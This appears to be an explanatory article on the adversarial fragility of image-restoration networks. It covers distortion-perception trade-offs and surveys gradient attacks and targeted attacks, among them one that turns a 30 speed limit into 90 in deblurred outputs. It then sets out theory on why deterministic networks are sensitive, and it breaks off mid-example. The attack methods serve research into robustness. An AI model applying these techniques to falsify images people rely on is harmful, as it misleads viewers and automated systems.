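# Adversarial vulnerability of deterministic image-restoration networks, and what robustness training can do about it

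## What does an image-restoration network do, and how is it judged?

Image restoration turns a degraded picture into a clean one. The damage may be blur, noise, heavy compression, missing regions or too few pixels. Phones, medical scanners and remote-sensing systems use restoration algorithms to produce their pictures, and the best algorithms are neural networks that learn from example images. Mathematicians call the task an inverse problem, in which one observes the output of a process and wants to recover the input.

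In many of these networks, a change to the input too small for anyone to see can visibly alter the output. Ohayon, Adrai and colleagues (2023), in *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones*, attribute this to a lack of randomness. They argue that a network that gives one fixed output per input must react sharply to small changes if its outputs look natural and agree with the inputs, while a network that draws at random from the possible outputs need not. Judging that claim requires defining some terms, especially "look natural" and "agree with the inputs".

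### Many sharp images, one small one

Most of the definitions can be explained with 4× super-resolution, which makes a picture four times as wide and four times as high. The simplest way to produce the small picture is to replace each 4×4 block of pixels with its average. (Benchmarks mostly use bicubic interpolation, a smoother weighting of neighbouring pixels, but it loses the same kind of information.) A small pixel of value 150 could then have come from any 16 values that average 150, and changes to the original block that sum to zero leave the small pixel the same.

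For any noiseless linear process K, *Consecutive Posterior Fusion for Diffusive Recovery of Unobservable Image Structures* (Morotti, Evangelista and Loli Piccolomini, 2026) writes an image x that fits the measurement y as x = K†y + z. K†y is the part of the image that y determines; for block averaging, it is a flat block of 150s. z is any pattern that K turns into zero. Since z can take infinitely many values, infinitely many images fit y. *DeepSEE* (2020) criticizes existing super-resolution methods for treating the task as one-to-one when it is one-to-many.

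A degradation is the process that turns a clean image X into the measurement Y. It may be fixed, like block averaging, or partly random, as when a sensor adds noise. It is non-invertible when no method can recover X exactly from Y. For example, many different blocks of pixels have an average value of 150. Most are static that no camera records, and a few are edges, hair or brick, so some candidates are much more probable than others. The posterior, p(X|Y), is the probability distribution of clean images given the measurement.

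A deterministic network always returns the same output, X̂ = f(Y), for the same input Y. A stochastic network also takes a random seed Z, so its output, X̂ = G(Y, Z), can differ for the same input. A posterior sampler is a stochastic method whose outputs for each input follow the posterior. The minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator is deterministic and returns the average of the posterior.

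### Three yardsticks in a world of two images

Suppose that only two sharp images exist, A and B, and that they are equally common. In A every 4×4 block is dark on the left (grey level 100) and bright on the right (200), and B has the halves swapped. Grey levels run from 0 for black to 255 for white. Both images shrink to the same flat picture of 150s, so the posterior gives each of them a probability of one half. Here is how three methods would fare:

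| Method | Mean squared error | PSNR | Best judge's success | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return the average, a flat grey (MMSE estimator) | 2,500 | 14.15 dB | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always return A | 5,000 | 11.14 dB | 75% | 100% | 50% |
| Toss a coin between A and B (posterior sampler) | 5,000 | 11.14 dB | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Distortion is how far the output lies from the true image. It is usually measured by the mean squared error (MSE) over pixels, or by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which expresses the MSE in decibels: PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE). Higher PSNR is better, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB. The flat grey is off by 50 levels at every pixel whichever image is the true one, so its MSE is 2,500. Returning A gives an MSE of 0 half the time and 10,000 the other half, when every pixel is off by 100 levels, for an average of 5,000. The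 flat grey, which is the average of the two possible images, therefore has the lowest expected MSE of any output, even though it is never the true image.

Perceptual quality measures how close the distribution of all outputs is to the distribution of natural images, and it is perfect when the two are equal. *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017) relates it to a test in which a judge sees one picture, equally likely to be real or an output, and has to say which it is. The best possible judge succeeds with probability ½ + ½d, where d is the total-variation distance between the two distributions (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of images). This judge is always right when the outputs are flat grey (d = 1), and right half the time when they come from the coin toss (d = 0).

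Precision and recall measure two parts of the same comparison. Precision is the share of outputs that look like natural images, and recall is the share of natural images that the method can produce. The method that always returns A shows why both matter. Its precision is perfect, but its recall is only one half, and a judge who has seen enough outputs will notice the missing images.

Nobody knows the two distributions for real photographs, so researchers estimate the distance between them from finite sets of pictures. One such distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is a crude measure when computed on raw pixels. In the two-image world, it places both the flat grey and the always-A method 50 grey levels per pixel from the truth, though only the flat grey looks wrong. The common practical measure,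 the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares features instead of pixels. Researchers pass both sets of pictures through Inception-V3, a network built to classify photographs, and compare the means and covariances of the resulting features, with a lower FID indicating a closer match.

An output is consistent with the input if degrading it again gives back the measurement. All three methods in the table are consistent, since every block they return averages 150. For real networks, organisers of super-resolution challenges have accepted outputs as consistent if the PSNR between the re-shrunk output and the input is at least 45 dB. A developer can also enforce consistency exactly with a fixed final layer, described in *Explorable Super Resolution* (2019), that projects any output onto the set of images that match the input when shrunk. For block averaging, this layer would raise or lower all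 the pixel values in a block equally until their average matches the input.

Neither perceptual quality nor consistency is enough alone. A method that ignores its input and returns a random photograph has perfect perceptual quality but is useless. *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024) therefore combines the two as joint perceptual quality, which measures how close the distribution of (output, input) pairs is to that of (true image, input) pairs. Random photographs fail this test because they do not match the inputs they are paired with. The combined measure also covers random degradations, for which consistency is hard to define because one clean image can produce many different noisy measurements.

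### Accuracy against realism

The conflict between accuracy and realism in the example of the flat grey and the coin toss is general. Blau and Michaeli define P(D) as the smallest distance from natural images that any method can reach while keeping its average distortion at or below D. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows, whatever the distortion measure, and that the curve is convex for most of the usual distances between distributions. A method on the curve can become more accurate only by looking less natural, and vice versa. Convexity makes this trade-off most severe at the two ends of the curve, so the last small gain in accuracy requires a large loss of realism.

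For squared error they also cap the price. A posterior sampler has perfect perceptual quality and exactly twice the lowest possible squared error, so nobody has to give up more than 3 dB. The full curve came later, from Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*. For squared error and the Wasserstein-2 distance (the version that averages squared distances and takes the root), *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates their result as

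D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

where D* is the error of the MMSE estimator and P* its distance from natural images. In the two-image world D* is 2,500 and P* is 50, so perfect realism costs 5,000, the full factor of 2. A method that tosses the coin but fades the stripes halfway towards grey has an error of 3,125. It closes half of the distance for about 1 dB.

Returning the single most probable image instead of an average always gives a sharp result, but this can fail too. Blau and Michaeli tried it on noisy pictures made of handwritten digits, with one blank tile added to the pool for every ten digits. As the noise rose, more and more tiles were restored as blank because that was the most probable answer. Each restored tile was a valid image, but the collection looked nothing like the source.

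Human ratings show the trade-off in real networks. In *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network*, Ledig, Theis and colleagues (2016) asked 26 people to score 4× enlargements from 1 to 5. On a standard set of 100 photographs, their network SRResNet, trained on squared error, reached 27.58 dB and a mean score of 2.29. SRGAN, trained to produce realistic images, reached 25.16 dB but scored 3.56. The original photographs scored 4.46.

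The pattern still holds ten years later. *The Fourth Challenge on Image Super-Resolution (×4) at NTIRE 2026* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that ranked 31 teams separately by PSNR and by a perceptual score. The eight teams with the lowest PSNR took places two to nine on the perceptual list. The exception was SamsungAICamera, which came first on both lists, with a PSNR of 33.73 dB.

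That does not refute the theorem, because the trade-off constrains only methods that are already close to the curve. Until a network gets there, it can improve on both counts. The competition's perceptual score is also a sum of six image-quality measures, not a distance between distributions, and the Samsung team trained its network on all six. Another team, HONORAICamera, reported that a loss it had added to raise one of those measures could also introduce false textures.

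### How the networks learn

To train a network for accuracy, researchers shrink sharp photographs and adjust the network's weights until its outputs from the small copies match the originals as closely as possible, pixel by pixel. If this pixel loss is squared error, the ideal result is the minimum mean squared error (MMSE) estimator. *PULSE* (2020) describes that optimum for super-resolution as a weighted average of all the sharp images that shrink to the given input, which is why hair and grass come out smooth. The leading accuracy-trained networks today are transformers such as HAT and SwinIR, but a stronger network only gets closer to this average.

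A generative adversarial network, or GAN, adds a second network, the discriminator. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to tell outputs from real photographs and adjusting the restoration network so that the discriminator errs more often. The restoration network's loss is the distortion plus λ times this adversarial term. Blau and Michaeli trained denoisers with λ between 0 and 0.3, and as λ increased, the outputs went from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate. In a conditional GAN, strictly defined, the discriminator receives the input alongside the output, so training aims at joint perceptual quality, and the theoretical optimum is a posterior sampler. But in practice, a network with a seed often learns to ignore it and returns nearly the same output every time for a given input, a failure called conditional mode collapse. Many developers expect this and leave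 the seed out, which makes the network deterministic by design.

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. Training mixes a clean image x₀ with random noise ε, as xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε, and fits a network to predict ε from the mixture at every noise level. Generation starts from pure noise and repeatedly estimates the clean image, then adds back a little less noise than before. This yields a natural image, but not one that fits a given measurement, so a diffusion posterior sampler corrects the clean estimate at every step. DDNM, the method that Morotti and colleagues build on, keeps the model's estimate of the pattern z and replaces the rest with K†y (with block averaging, this is the same shift of each block as before). The starting noise serves as the seed. Flow models instead learn a path that carries one distribution into another. *Posterior-Mean Rectified Flow* (Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad, 2024)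 first predicts the posterior average and then moves it along such a path to a sharp image. The aim is the lowest squared error that perfect perceptual quality allows.

### Why users want one answer

Ohayon and colleagues observe that deterministic methods are much more common in practice, even though posterior samplers exist, and their paper on the perception-robustness trade-off gives several reasons. A radiologist wants a single best estimate to diagnose from, and does not want the same scan to yield a different picture on a second run. A deterministic network is also simpler to build, because the developer only has to define a loss and minimise it. Its output is quicker to act on, which matters in a self-driving car, because there is no need to reduce many candidate images to one decision. These reasons are plausible, though the paper supports them with examples of use and not a survey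 of users.

Fixing the seed of a stochastic network does not avoid the problem. It makes the output repeatable, but the network becomes deterministic again, because G(Y, z₀) with a constant z₀ is a function of Y alone. Repeatable output can still be wrong, as it is half of the time for the always-A method in the two-image world. Ledig and colleagues themselves cautioned that methods that invent fine detail may be less suitable for medical use or surveillance.

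### Measuring sensitivity

An adversarial attack is a small change to the input, chosen to alter the output as much as possible or in a particular direction. The attacker usually finds this change by following the network's gradients, under a limit such as one grey level per pixel. Random noise of the same size is a much weaker test because it rarely points in the direction to which the network is most sensitive.

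Suppose an attack moves every input pixel by 1 grey level, up or down. The PSNR between the original and the attacked input is then 48.13 dB, a difference nobody sees. If the output pixels move by 10 grey levels, the network has a gain of 10 at that input, and its two outputs agree only to 28.13 dB. For comparison, plain enlargement that copies each small pixel into a 4×4 block has a gain of 1. (These gains are per pixel. Ordinary Euclidean lengths multiply them by 4, since the output has 16 times as many pixels, but they do so for every 4× network alike.)

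The Lipschitz constant is the largest such ratio over all pairs of inputs, that is, the smallest K for which

‖f(y₁) − f(y₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖y₁ − y₂‖

always holds. An attack with a gain of 10 proves that K is at least 10 on the same scale, and a failed attack proves nothing, because a better search might have succeeded. The constant also describes only the worst pair. A network could be calm almost everywhere and still have an enormous K because of one bad spot, so experimenters usually report the gain averaged over many test images.

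Robustness training is any training that penalises output changes under small input changes. In its simplest form, the developer adds to the usual loss the squared difference between the outputs for y and y + δ, multiplied by a weight that sets how much stability counts. The change δ can be random, or it can be the worst one that an attack finds, which takes more computation because the search has to run again at every training step. A developer can also train the network to produce the correct clean image from attacked inputs.

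## How strongly do small input changes disturb real networks?

Researchers have measured the sensitivity of restoration networks since at least 2019. Most of these measurements use versions of one attack, which is both a threat to a network and a way to measure its gain.

### The gradient attack

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the attack from work on image classifiers. The attacker knows the network's weights and tries to raise the distance between the new output and the old one,

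L(y′) = ‖f(y′) − f(y)‖₂

where y is the original input and y′ the altered one. The true image does not appear in L, which suits an attacker, who rarely has it. The attacker computes the gradient of L for every input pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves each pixel a small step in that direction:

y′ ← y′ + (α/T) · sign(∇L(y′))

After each step, the attacker brings any pixel that has moved more than α from its original value or left the valid range back within these limits. This procedure is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which Choi and colleagues ran for T = 50 steps. The similar projected gradient descent (PGD) method starts from a random point inside the α limit. The random start helps because L is at its minimum at the unaltered input, where the gradient gives no direction.

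The limit α is usually written as a fraction with denominator 255, because the software scales pixel values from 0–255 to 0–1. At α = 1/255, no pixel changes by more than one grey level, so the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) between the two inputs is at least 48.13 dB. A limit of 8/255, which many attack studies use, guarantees only 30.07 dB. Choi and colleagues treat any two images above 30 dB as visually identical, though this is a rough rule.

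Attacks often change the input by much less than the limit allows. Choi and colleagues attacked EDSR, a large convolutional network, on a standard set of five images with a limit of 8/255, or 8 grey levels per pixel. The PSNR between the original and attacked inputs was 41.37 dB, which corresponds to a typical change of about 2 grey levels. The PSNR between the resulting outputs was only 17.05 dB, or about 36 grey levels, so the typical change per pixel grew by a factor of about 16.

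Any measured gain is a lower bound, and how far it falls below the true maximum depends on the strength of the attack. In *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution*, Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025) changed only the step sizes of their attack, from equal steps to steps that start large and shrink. The agreement between the outputs for clean and attacked inputs fell from 22.87 to 17.07 dB at 8× enlargement, so the measured gain nearly doubled on the same network. A weak attack can also hide differences between networks. According to *CosPGD* (2023), the deblurring network NAFNet seemed about as robust as a simpler baseline under ordinary PGD, and only after 20 steps did it prove less robust.

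Testing a network only with random noise can make it look stable when it is vulnerable to attack. In *RefSR-Adv*, Dai and Jiang (2026) compared Gaussian noise with an adversarial attack on four super-resolution networks, limiting both to 8/255. The noise reduced accuracy by 0.01 to 0.20 dB, while the attack reduced it by 3.56 to 10.64 dB.

### Super-resolution and deblurring

Choi and colleagues attacked eight 4× super-resolution networks. The table gives their results on BSD100, a set of 100 photographs, at a limit of 8/255. The last column converts the PSNR between the clean and attacked outputs into a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel.

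| Network | Parameters (millions) | GAN training | Output PSNR under attack | Typical output change (grey levels) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | yes | 9.57 dB | 85 |
| RRDB | 16.7 | no | 14.59 dB | 48 |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | yes | 15.02 dB | 45 |
| RCAN | 15.6 | no | 15.89 dB | 41 |
| EDSR | 43.1 | no | 16.14 dB | 40 |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | no | 19.19 dB | 28 |
| CARN | 1.1 | no | 19.40 dB | 27 |
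| CARN-M | 0.3 | no | 26.66 dB | 12 |

All eight networks are fragile, including the six trained without a GAN. Bicubic interpolation, which has no trained weights, was much more stable. Choi and colleagues conclude that the two GAN-trained networks suffer most, but their results support this only for ESRGAN, since RRDB was slightly less stable than 4PP-EUSR. Size also matters, as the three smallest networks are the three most stable. 4PP-EUSR has less than half the parameters of RRDB, so a fair comparison of training methods has to hold size fixed. ESRGAN and RRDB allow that because they have the same structure and differ only in training, and ESRGAN's output moved almost twice as far.

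Input changes that Choi and colleagues had computed for the other seven networks also lowered ESRGAN's output to between 15.15 and 18.94 dB, about as low as EDSR or RCAN fell under attacks made specifically for them. The changes computed for ESRGAN left every other network above 24 dB. ESRGAN therefore responds strongly to many different patterns, not just to a single direction that only a long search can find.

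An attacker also does not need a separate search for each photograph. For each network, Choi and colleagues found a single pattern that damages its outputs across all of BSD100, though the change must be slightly larger. They also altered only the central part of an image and measured the damage outside it. For ESRGAN, the quality of the unaltered surroundings fell below 30 dB in nearly every setting, because each convolutional layer mixes a pixel with its neighbours and a deep network has hundreds of such layers. To check sensitivity without running the attack, they drew 1,024 random changes of at most one grey level per image and recorded the steepest gradient. This index ranked the networks in much the same order, with ESRGAN again the most sensitive.

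Deblurring networks were at least as easy to disturb. *On Adversarial Robustness of Deep Image Deblurring* (Gandikota, Chandramouli and Moeller, 2022) tested attacks on four networks, using ten images, five of them faces, blurred with eight kernels. Two of the networks, MPRNet and DeblurGANv2, are blind, meaning that they receive only the blurred image. The other two, a deep Wiener network that applies a classical deblurring filter to learned features and a recurrent network modelled on gradient descent, also receive the blur kernel. With a limit of 4/255, the attack lowered accuracy on faces from 27.13 to 5.65 dB for DeblurGANv2, from 26.81 to 11.29 dB for MPRNet, from 22.91 to 11.65 dB for the deep Wiener network, and only from 26.98 to 24.13 dB for the recurrent network.

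Gandikota and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which move the output toward a picture of the attacker's choice rather than just away from the original output. At 4/255, MPRNet's face outputs matched the attacker's target to 26.80 dB, about as closely as they match the true face without an attack (26.81 dB). In the examples shown, a woman became a baby and an elephant became a tiger. An attack at 4/255 also changed a speed limit of 30 to 90 in the outputs of both blind networks. The deep Wiener network needed 12/255 for the same change, and the recurrent network's output barely changed.

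Gandikota and colleagues offer two reasons for the weakness of the two blind networks. Blind networks have to estimate more, and these two were trained only on clean inputs, whereas the other two were trained with noise. The first reason has some direct support. When the experimenters reduced the blur kernel from 25 to 17 to 11 pixels, attacks on the other two networks became less effective, so sensitivity grew with the amount of missing information. However, training with noise was clearly not enough to protect the deep Wiener network. The recurrent network's apparent robustness may come partly from how it was tested. Attacking the full network took too much computation, so the experimenters computed the input changes on a version with 10 internal steps and then tested them on one with 50.

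Transformers have replaced convolutional networks at the top of many restoration benchmarks, but they are also vulnerable to small input changes. *On the unreasonable vulnerability of transformers for image restoration* (Agnihotri, Gandikota and Grabinski, 2023) attacked Restormer, NAFNet and a related baseline on real motion-blurred photographs and found them highly susceptible.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

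Newer designs can be attacked in new ways. Arbitrary-scale networks such as LIIF turn the small picture into a continuous function that returns a colour at any coordinate, so one network can enlarge by 2× or by 30×. Attacking the finished enlargement takes a lot of time and memory at large scales, so Huang and colleagues attacked the colours at a few random coordinates in each part of the picture, which takes about the same time and memory at every scale. One altered input then degrades all the enlargements. On BSD100, LIIF's outputs for clean and attacked inputs agreed to between 16.56 and 17.85 dB at every scale from 2× to 30×. Even at 1.01×, which adds only a pixel or so in each direction, they agreed to just 27.10 dB.

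For 4× enlargement, CiaoSR, the newest of the three networks in the main test, and LIIF have similar gains (output change divided by input change), at about 10.5 and 12. CiaoSR has the worst output score of the three, 12.35 dB against 16.62 dB for LIIF, but its attacked inputs also differ more from the clean ones (32.80 dB against 38.36 dB). LIIF's software scales pixels from −1 to 1, so the nominal limit of 8/255 probably came to only four grey levels for LIIF.

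Huang and colleagues then asked 60 people to compare clean and attacked pictures in pairs. For the small inputs, 44% of answers were "cannot decide", and the rest split almost evenly between the two versions. For the enlargements, 84% preferred the clean one. The attack also affected a face detector. It found 56% of the faces in small pictures and 77% after LIIF had enlarged them, but only 20% when LIIF enlarged attacked versions, fewer than with no enlargement at all.

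Reference-based super-resolution sharpens a low-resolution picture using texture from a second, sharp photograph of a similar scene. Dai and Jiang altered only the second photograph, so a system that verifies just its main input, for instance with a digital signature, would not detect the attack. At 8/255, the accuracy of DATSR, a transformer, fell from 27.76 to 17.12 dB on the CUFED5 benchmark. SSMTF, a 2025 network built on the newer Mamba architecture, fell from 28.13 to 18.88 dB. Two older networks, TTSR and MASA, lost only 3.56 and 4.96 dB. Dai and Jiang attribute the gap to the older networks shrinking the reference before using it, which blurs away much of the attack. They tested only deterministic networks, reasoning that diffusion models, with their random denoising, work differently.

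### Does fragility rise with quality?

These studies show that restoration networks are fragile, but they don't show that networks with natural-looking outputs must be. Ohayon and colleagues provide the most direct comparison in their paper on the perception-robustness trade-off. They use it to illustrate a theorem that the lower bound on a network's Lipschitz constant rises as joint perceptual quality improves.

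The study tested fourteen deterministic 4× super-resolution networks with their published weights: ESRGAN, RRDB, GAN-trained and accuracy-trained versions of the transformer SwinIR, BSRGAN, BSRNet, RealESRGAN, FeMaSR, DAN, SR-ResCGAN, and two versions each of RealSR and FSSR. The inputs came from 100 DIV2K photographs under three degradations: bicubic downscaling and two degradations from challenges on real-world super-resolution.

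To measure sensitivity, Ohayon and colleagues ran I-FGSM on every input with a limit of 1/255 and averaged the ratio ‖f(y′) − f(y)‖ / ‖y′ − y‖ over all images. This average, K̄, is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. They kept the limit small because the theorem concerns inputs that could really occur, and a larger change might produce an input that no camera would. They interpret K̄ as the number of grey levels the output changes per grey level of change in the input, but their formula uses Euclidean lengths, so this interpretation holds only after dividing K̄ by 4.

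For joint perceptual quality they adapted FID to pairs. They cut each input into overlapping patches of 32×32 pixels, and each original and output into the matching patches of 128×128 pixels, which gave 46,500 pairs. Inception-V3 turns every patch into 2,048 features, and joining the features of a large patch to those of its small partner gives 4,096 numbers per pair. The joint FID is then the usual Fréchet distance between the real pairs and the restored pairs,

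‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where m₁ and m₂ are the means of the two sets and C₁ and C₂ their covariances. The input patches are identical in both sets. What the joint version adds to plain FID is therefore only the correlation between the features of the output and those of the input. An output that ignored its input would get that correlation wrong.

Under all three degradations, the networks with lower joint FID had higher K̄. K̄ is an average over 100 photographs, so a high value means the network is unstable around many ordinary inputs, whereas the theorem guarantees only one bad pair.

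Ohayon and colleagues left some networks out of the main plots because they lay too far from the trade-off, and put the complete set in an appendix. The omission matters less than it may seem, because the lower bound rules out only networks that are both natural-looking and stable, so a network that is unnatural and fragile is consistent with it. Still, the omission makes the remaining points line up better than the theorem requires, and anyone who reads the main plots as a correlation will overestimate its strength. The absence of networks that are both natural-looking and stable is only modest evidence for the trade-off, because the developers were aiming for accuracy or realism and nobody had tried to achieve both properties.

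The fourteen networks also differ in architecture, training photographs and training degradations, any of which could affect K̄. The three pairs that share a design but not a training objective (ESRGAN and RRDB, BSRGAN and BSRNet, the two SwinIRs) are therefore more informative than the full set. Choi and colleagues had already found a difference in the same direction between ESRGAN and RRDB, using a larger attack.

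Ohayon and colleagues repeated the comparison with joint versions of precision, recall and the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which compares the same Inception features through a kernel function. K̄ rose with quality on every measure. But they also found that joint KID tracks plain KID, so it doesn't measure consistency, meaning whether outputs match inputs. The KID plots therefore relate fragility only to how natural the outputs look. Joint FID contains some information about consistency, since two networks with the same FID can differ in joint FID, but it is unclear how much the link between K̄ and quality depends on that information.

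The most serious limitation, which Ohayon and colleagues acknowledge, is that every network at the high-quality end is a GAN. The plots therefore do not show whether natural-looking deterministic networks have to be fragile or whether GAN training happens to produce fragile networks.

### When a changed output still looks right

Many attacked outputs are visibly ruined. Choi and colleagues saw fingerprint-like patterns over the pictures from most of their networks, and a viewer who sees them knows not to trust the image. But attacking the GAN-trained SwinIR at one grey level produces different pictures that still look like valid restorations. Ohayon and colleagues themselves question whether this counts as damage if the new output is sharp and fits the input, since the original output was only one guess among many.

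Ohayon and colleagues answered this with an experiment in which a gender classifier labels the restored picture. They shrank 1,000 celebrity portraits to 32×32 pixels, added noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels, and restored them to 512×512 pixels with GFPGAN, a deterministic face-restoration network with high perceptual quality. They then used the gradient through both GFPGAN and the classifier to alter the small pictures so that the classifier would favour "female". The limit on the change was 16/255, much looser than in the K̄ measurements, but the change was barely visible in these noisy inputs. They evaluated the results with a second classifier that the attack had not used. For comparison, they trained RRDB on the same faces for pixel accuracy alone and attacked it in the same way.

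| Share of faces classified "female" | Before the attack | After the attack | Changed to "female" | Changed to "male" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GFPGAN | 63.3% | 72.2% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| RRDB, trained for accuracy | 59.1% | 56.9% | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The true share was 61.2%. On GFPGAN, the attack changed the classification of about a quarter of the "male" faces to "female", and some of these faces acquired makeup and jewellery. On RRDB, the total moved slightly in the opposite direction to the one the attack intended, and Ohayon and colleagues call that network robust to the attack.

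In the last two columns, RRDB's labels changed for 12.8% of the faces, against 9.7% for GFPGAN. The accuracy-trained network therefore did not give steadier classifications, but the attacker could not control which way they changed. Ohayon and colleagues suspect that the classifier is unstable where its two options are nearly equally likely. The difference between the networks was also less clear in a second version of the experiment, which aimed at older faces. The average predicted age rose by 6.5 years for GFPGAN, from 32.3 to 38.8, and by 3.9 years for RRDB, from 30.0 to 33.9. GFPGAN was easier to steer in both experiments, but the attack also raised the predicted ages for RRDB.

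Plausible outputs become harmful when an attacker can steer them. When a restoration network guesses a detail that the input does not contain, it will sometimes guess wrong, but over many pictures the errors can cancel. The proportion of women in GFPGAN's clean outputs was close to the true one. Under attack, 93 of the 97 labels that changed did so in the direction the attacker wanted. A single sharp output also does not show which of its details are guesses, so a user may not know to ask for the original. In one of Choi and colleagues' targeted attacks, ESRGAN enlarged a scorecard showing the number 87. With the input change limited to 16/255, the enlarged number became 89, and all 20 people who looked at it read 89.

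Some plausible changes are easier to catch. If an attack replaces a woman with a baby, blurring the output again and comparing it with the input would probably expose the attack, because the baby should not match the blurred photograph. This check fails when the input fits both answers, as a very small face may fit several ages. The attacker then only has to choose among the outputs that fit the input.

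### Amplified texture or missing randomness?

Choi and colleagues attribute the extra fragility of GAN-trained networks to their tendency to generate texture. A network trained on pixel error can leave a faint pattern weak, because smoothing keeps the error low when the true detail is uncertain. GAN training rewards sharp detail, so the network learns to turn faint patterns in the input into textures such as hair or brick. It also amplifies faint patterns added by an attacker. ESRGAN's response to changes computed for other networks fits this explanation well.

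Dai and Jiang attacked two versions of each of their four reference-based networks, one trained only on pixel error and the other on perceptual and GAN losses as well. The perceptual loss compares images by their features in a classification network rather than by their pixels.

| Loss of accuracy under attack (CUFED5) | Pixel error only | With perceptual and GAN losses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TTSR | 3.44 dB | 3.56 dB |
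| MASA | 2.80 dB | 4.96 dB |
| DATSR | 10.14 dB | 10.64 dB |
| SSMTF | 9.46 dB | 9.25 dB |

Three of the four networks fit the texture explanation, though only MASA does so by a wide margin. Dai and Jiang attribute the exception, SSMTF, to the way Mamba networks pass information along the whole image. It may instead come from measuring the damage in decibels. The version of SSMTF trained on pixel error starts with a smaller error, so the same added error lowers its PSNR more. In squared error, converted from the average PSNRs, the attack added roughly 740 to the version with the GAN loss and 680 to the other, which puts SSMTF in line with the other three. The choice of network matters far more here than the choice of loss. DATSR trained on pixel error alone lost about twice as many decibels as MASA trained with a GAN loss.

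Ohayon and colleagues attribute the sensitivity instead to the lack of a random seed. To produce outputs that look as varied as natural images, a network has to pick different candidates on different occasions. Without a seed, its choice can depend only on the input, so tiny differences between inputs have to produce the variation. The SwinIR outputs that change but stay valid seem to support this explanation, as does another of their experiments, with GFPGAN. They searched near one input for altered versions whose outputs were as far apart as possible, and obtained a series of credible faces that differed in gender and hair.

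The two accounts are compatible, but neither explains why RCAN and EDSR, which have no GAN loss, change their outputs by about 40 grey levels under an attack limited to 8. Training on squared error ideally yields the average of the possible images, which requires neither inventing texture nor choosing among candidates. Network size and depth seem to play a part, and the mixing of neighbouring pixels through many layers is a plausible mechanism.

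For networks with natural-looking outputs, though, the two explanations predict different results. If texture causes the fragility, a network that produces equally sharp detail should be just as fragile when it has a random seed. The seed should allow the network to be stable if the cause is missing randomness. Every network with natural-looking outputs in these experiments is deterministic, so the results can't show which explanation is right. Testing this requires a stochastic network with similarly sharp outputs, such as the super-resolution model SRFlow.

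## Why does a natural-looking deterministic network have to fill the space of images?

The claim that fragility comes from missing randomness rests on a theorem in the 2023 paper by Ohayon and colleagues. The theorem shows that when the measurement is a fixed, noiseless function of the image, Y = D(X), as in block averaging, the posterior sampler is the only method with both perfect consistency and perfect perceptual quality.

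### Only the posterior sampler is perfect on both counts

Every sharp image x shrinks to exactly one small picture, D(x), so a consistent method can return x only when its input is D(x). Suppose that one natural image in a million is x, and that four in a million shrink to D(x). To match natural images, the method must return x once in a million outputs, which means returning it for a quarter of the inputs that are D(x). A quarter is also the posterior probability of x given D(x), because x accounts for one in four of the natural images that shrink to D(x).

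Ohayon and colleagues prove the general case with Bayes' rule. If a method is consistent, then p(y | X̂ = x) = p(y | X = x), since both put all the probability on y = D(x). If it also has perfect perceptual quality, then p(X̂ = x) = p(X = x). Therefore

p(X̂ = x | y) = p(y | X̂ = x) · p(X̂ = x) / p(y) = p(y | X = x) · p(X = x) / p(y) = p(X = x | y)

and the method is the posterior sampler. Conversely, a posterior sampler is consistent because every image with a positive posterior probability shrinks to y. It has perfect perceptual quality because averaging the posterior over all measurements gives back the distribution of natural images.

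A deterministic network puts all its probability on one output per input, while the posterior is spread over several images. A consistent deterministic network therefore cannot have perfect perceptual quality unless each input has only one possible answer, in which case it can restore the image without error.

The theorem also means that a developer who uses a fixed final layer to enforce exact consistency can aim for the posterior sampler with a discriminator that never sees the input. But the theorem rules out only a perfect deterministic network, and no real network is perfect, so it isn't enough to predict fragility. Predicting fragility requires looking at how a deterministic network comes close to perfection.

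### Coming close requires steep changes

In the two-image world, where A and B both shrink to the same flat grey, a deterministic network always receives the same input and so must always return the same image. It cannot reproduce the mix of A and B. If the overall brightness varies, the small picture might have any grey level from 140 to 160, with both stripe patterns still equally common at every level. The network could then alternate between the patterns, returning stripes that are dark on the left for inputs between 140.0 and 140.1, stripes that are dark on the right for inputs between 140.1 and 140.2, and so on. Every output would be natural and consistent with its input, and each pattern would appear half the time. But changing the input by 0.1 grey levels could change every output pixel by about 100.

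The same thing happens in general, for two reasons. First, if the Wasserstein distance is small, almost every natural image must have some output close to it. If a share s of natural images were farther than r from every output, the distance would be at least s · r. So the outputs have to spread through the whole space of natural images, which Ohayon and colleagues call filling up the space. Second, consistency determines which inputs those outputs come from. If the network has outputs near two very different images that shrink to the same y, both outputs shrink to something close to y, because similar images shrink to similar small pictures. A consistent output shrinks to its own input, so both inputs are close to y and nearly identical, even though their outputs are very different. In 2024, Ohayon and colleagues turned this idea into a general lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

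### A zigzag in a disk

The 2023 paper illustrates the effect with a problem small enough to draw. X is a random point in a disk of radius 1, Y is its horizontal coordinate, and the task is to recover the whole point. Given Y, the true height is equally likely to be anywhere between −√(1 − Y²) and √(1 − Y²). Ohayon and colleagues wrote down a family of deterministic methods by hand:

X̂ = (Y, √(1 − Y²) · sin(αY))

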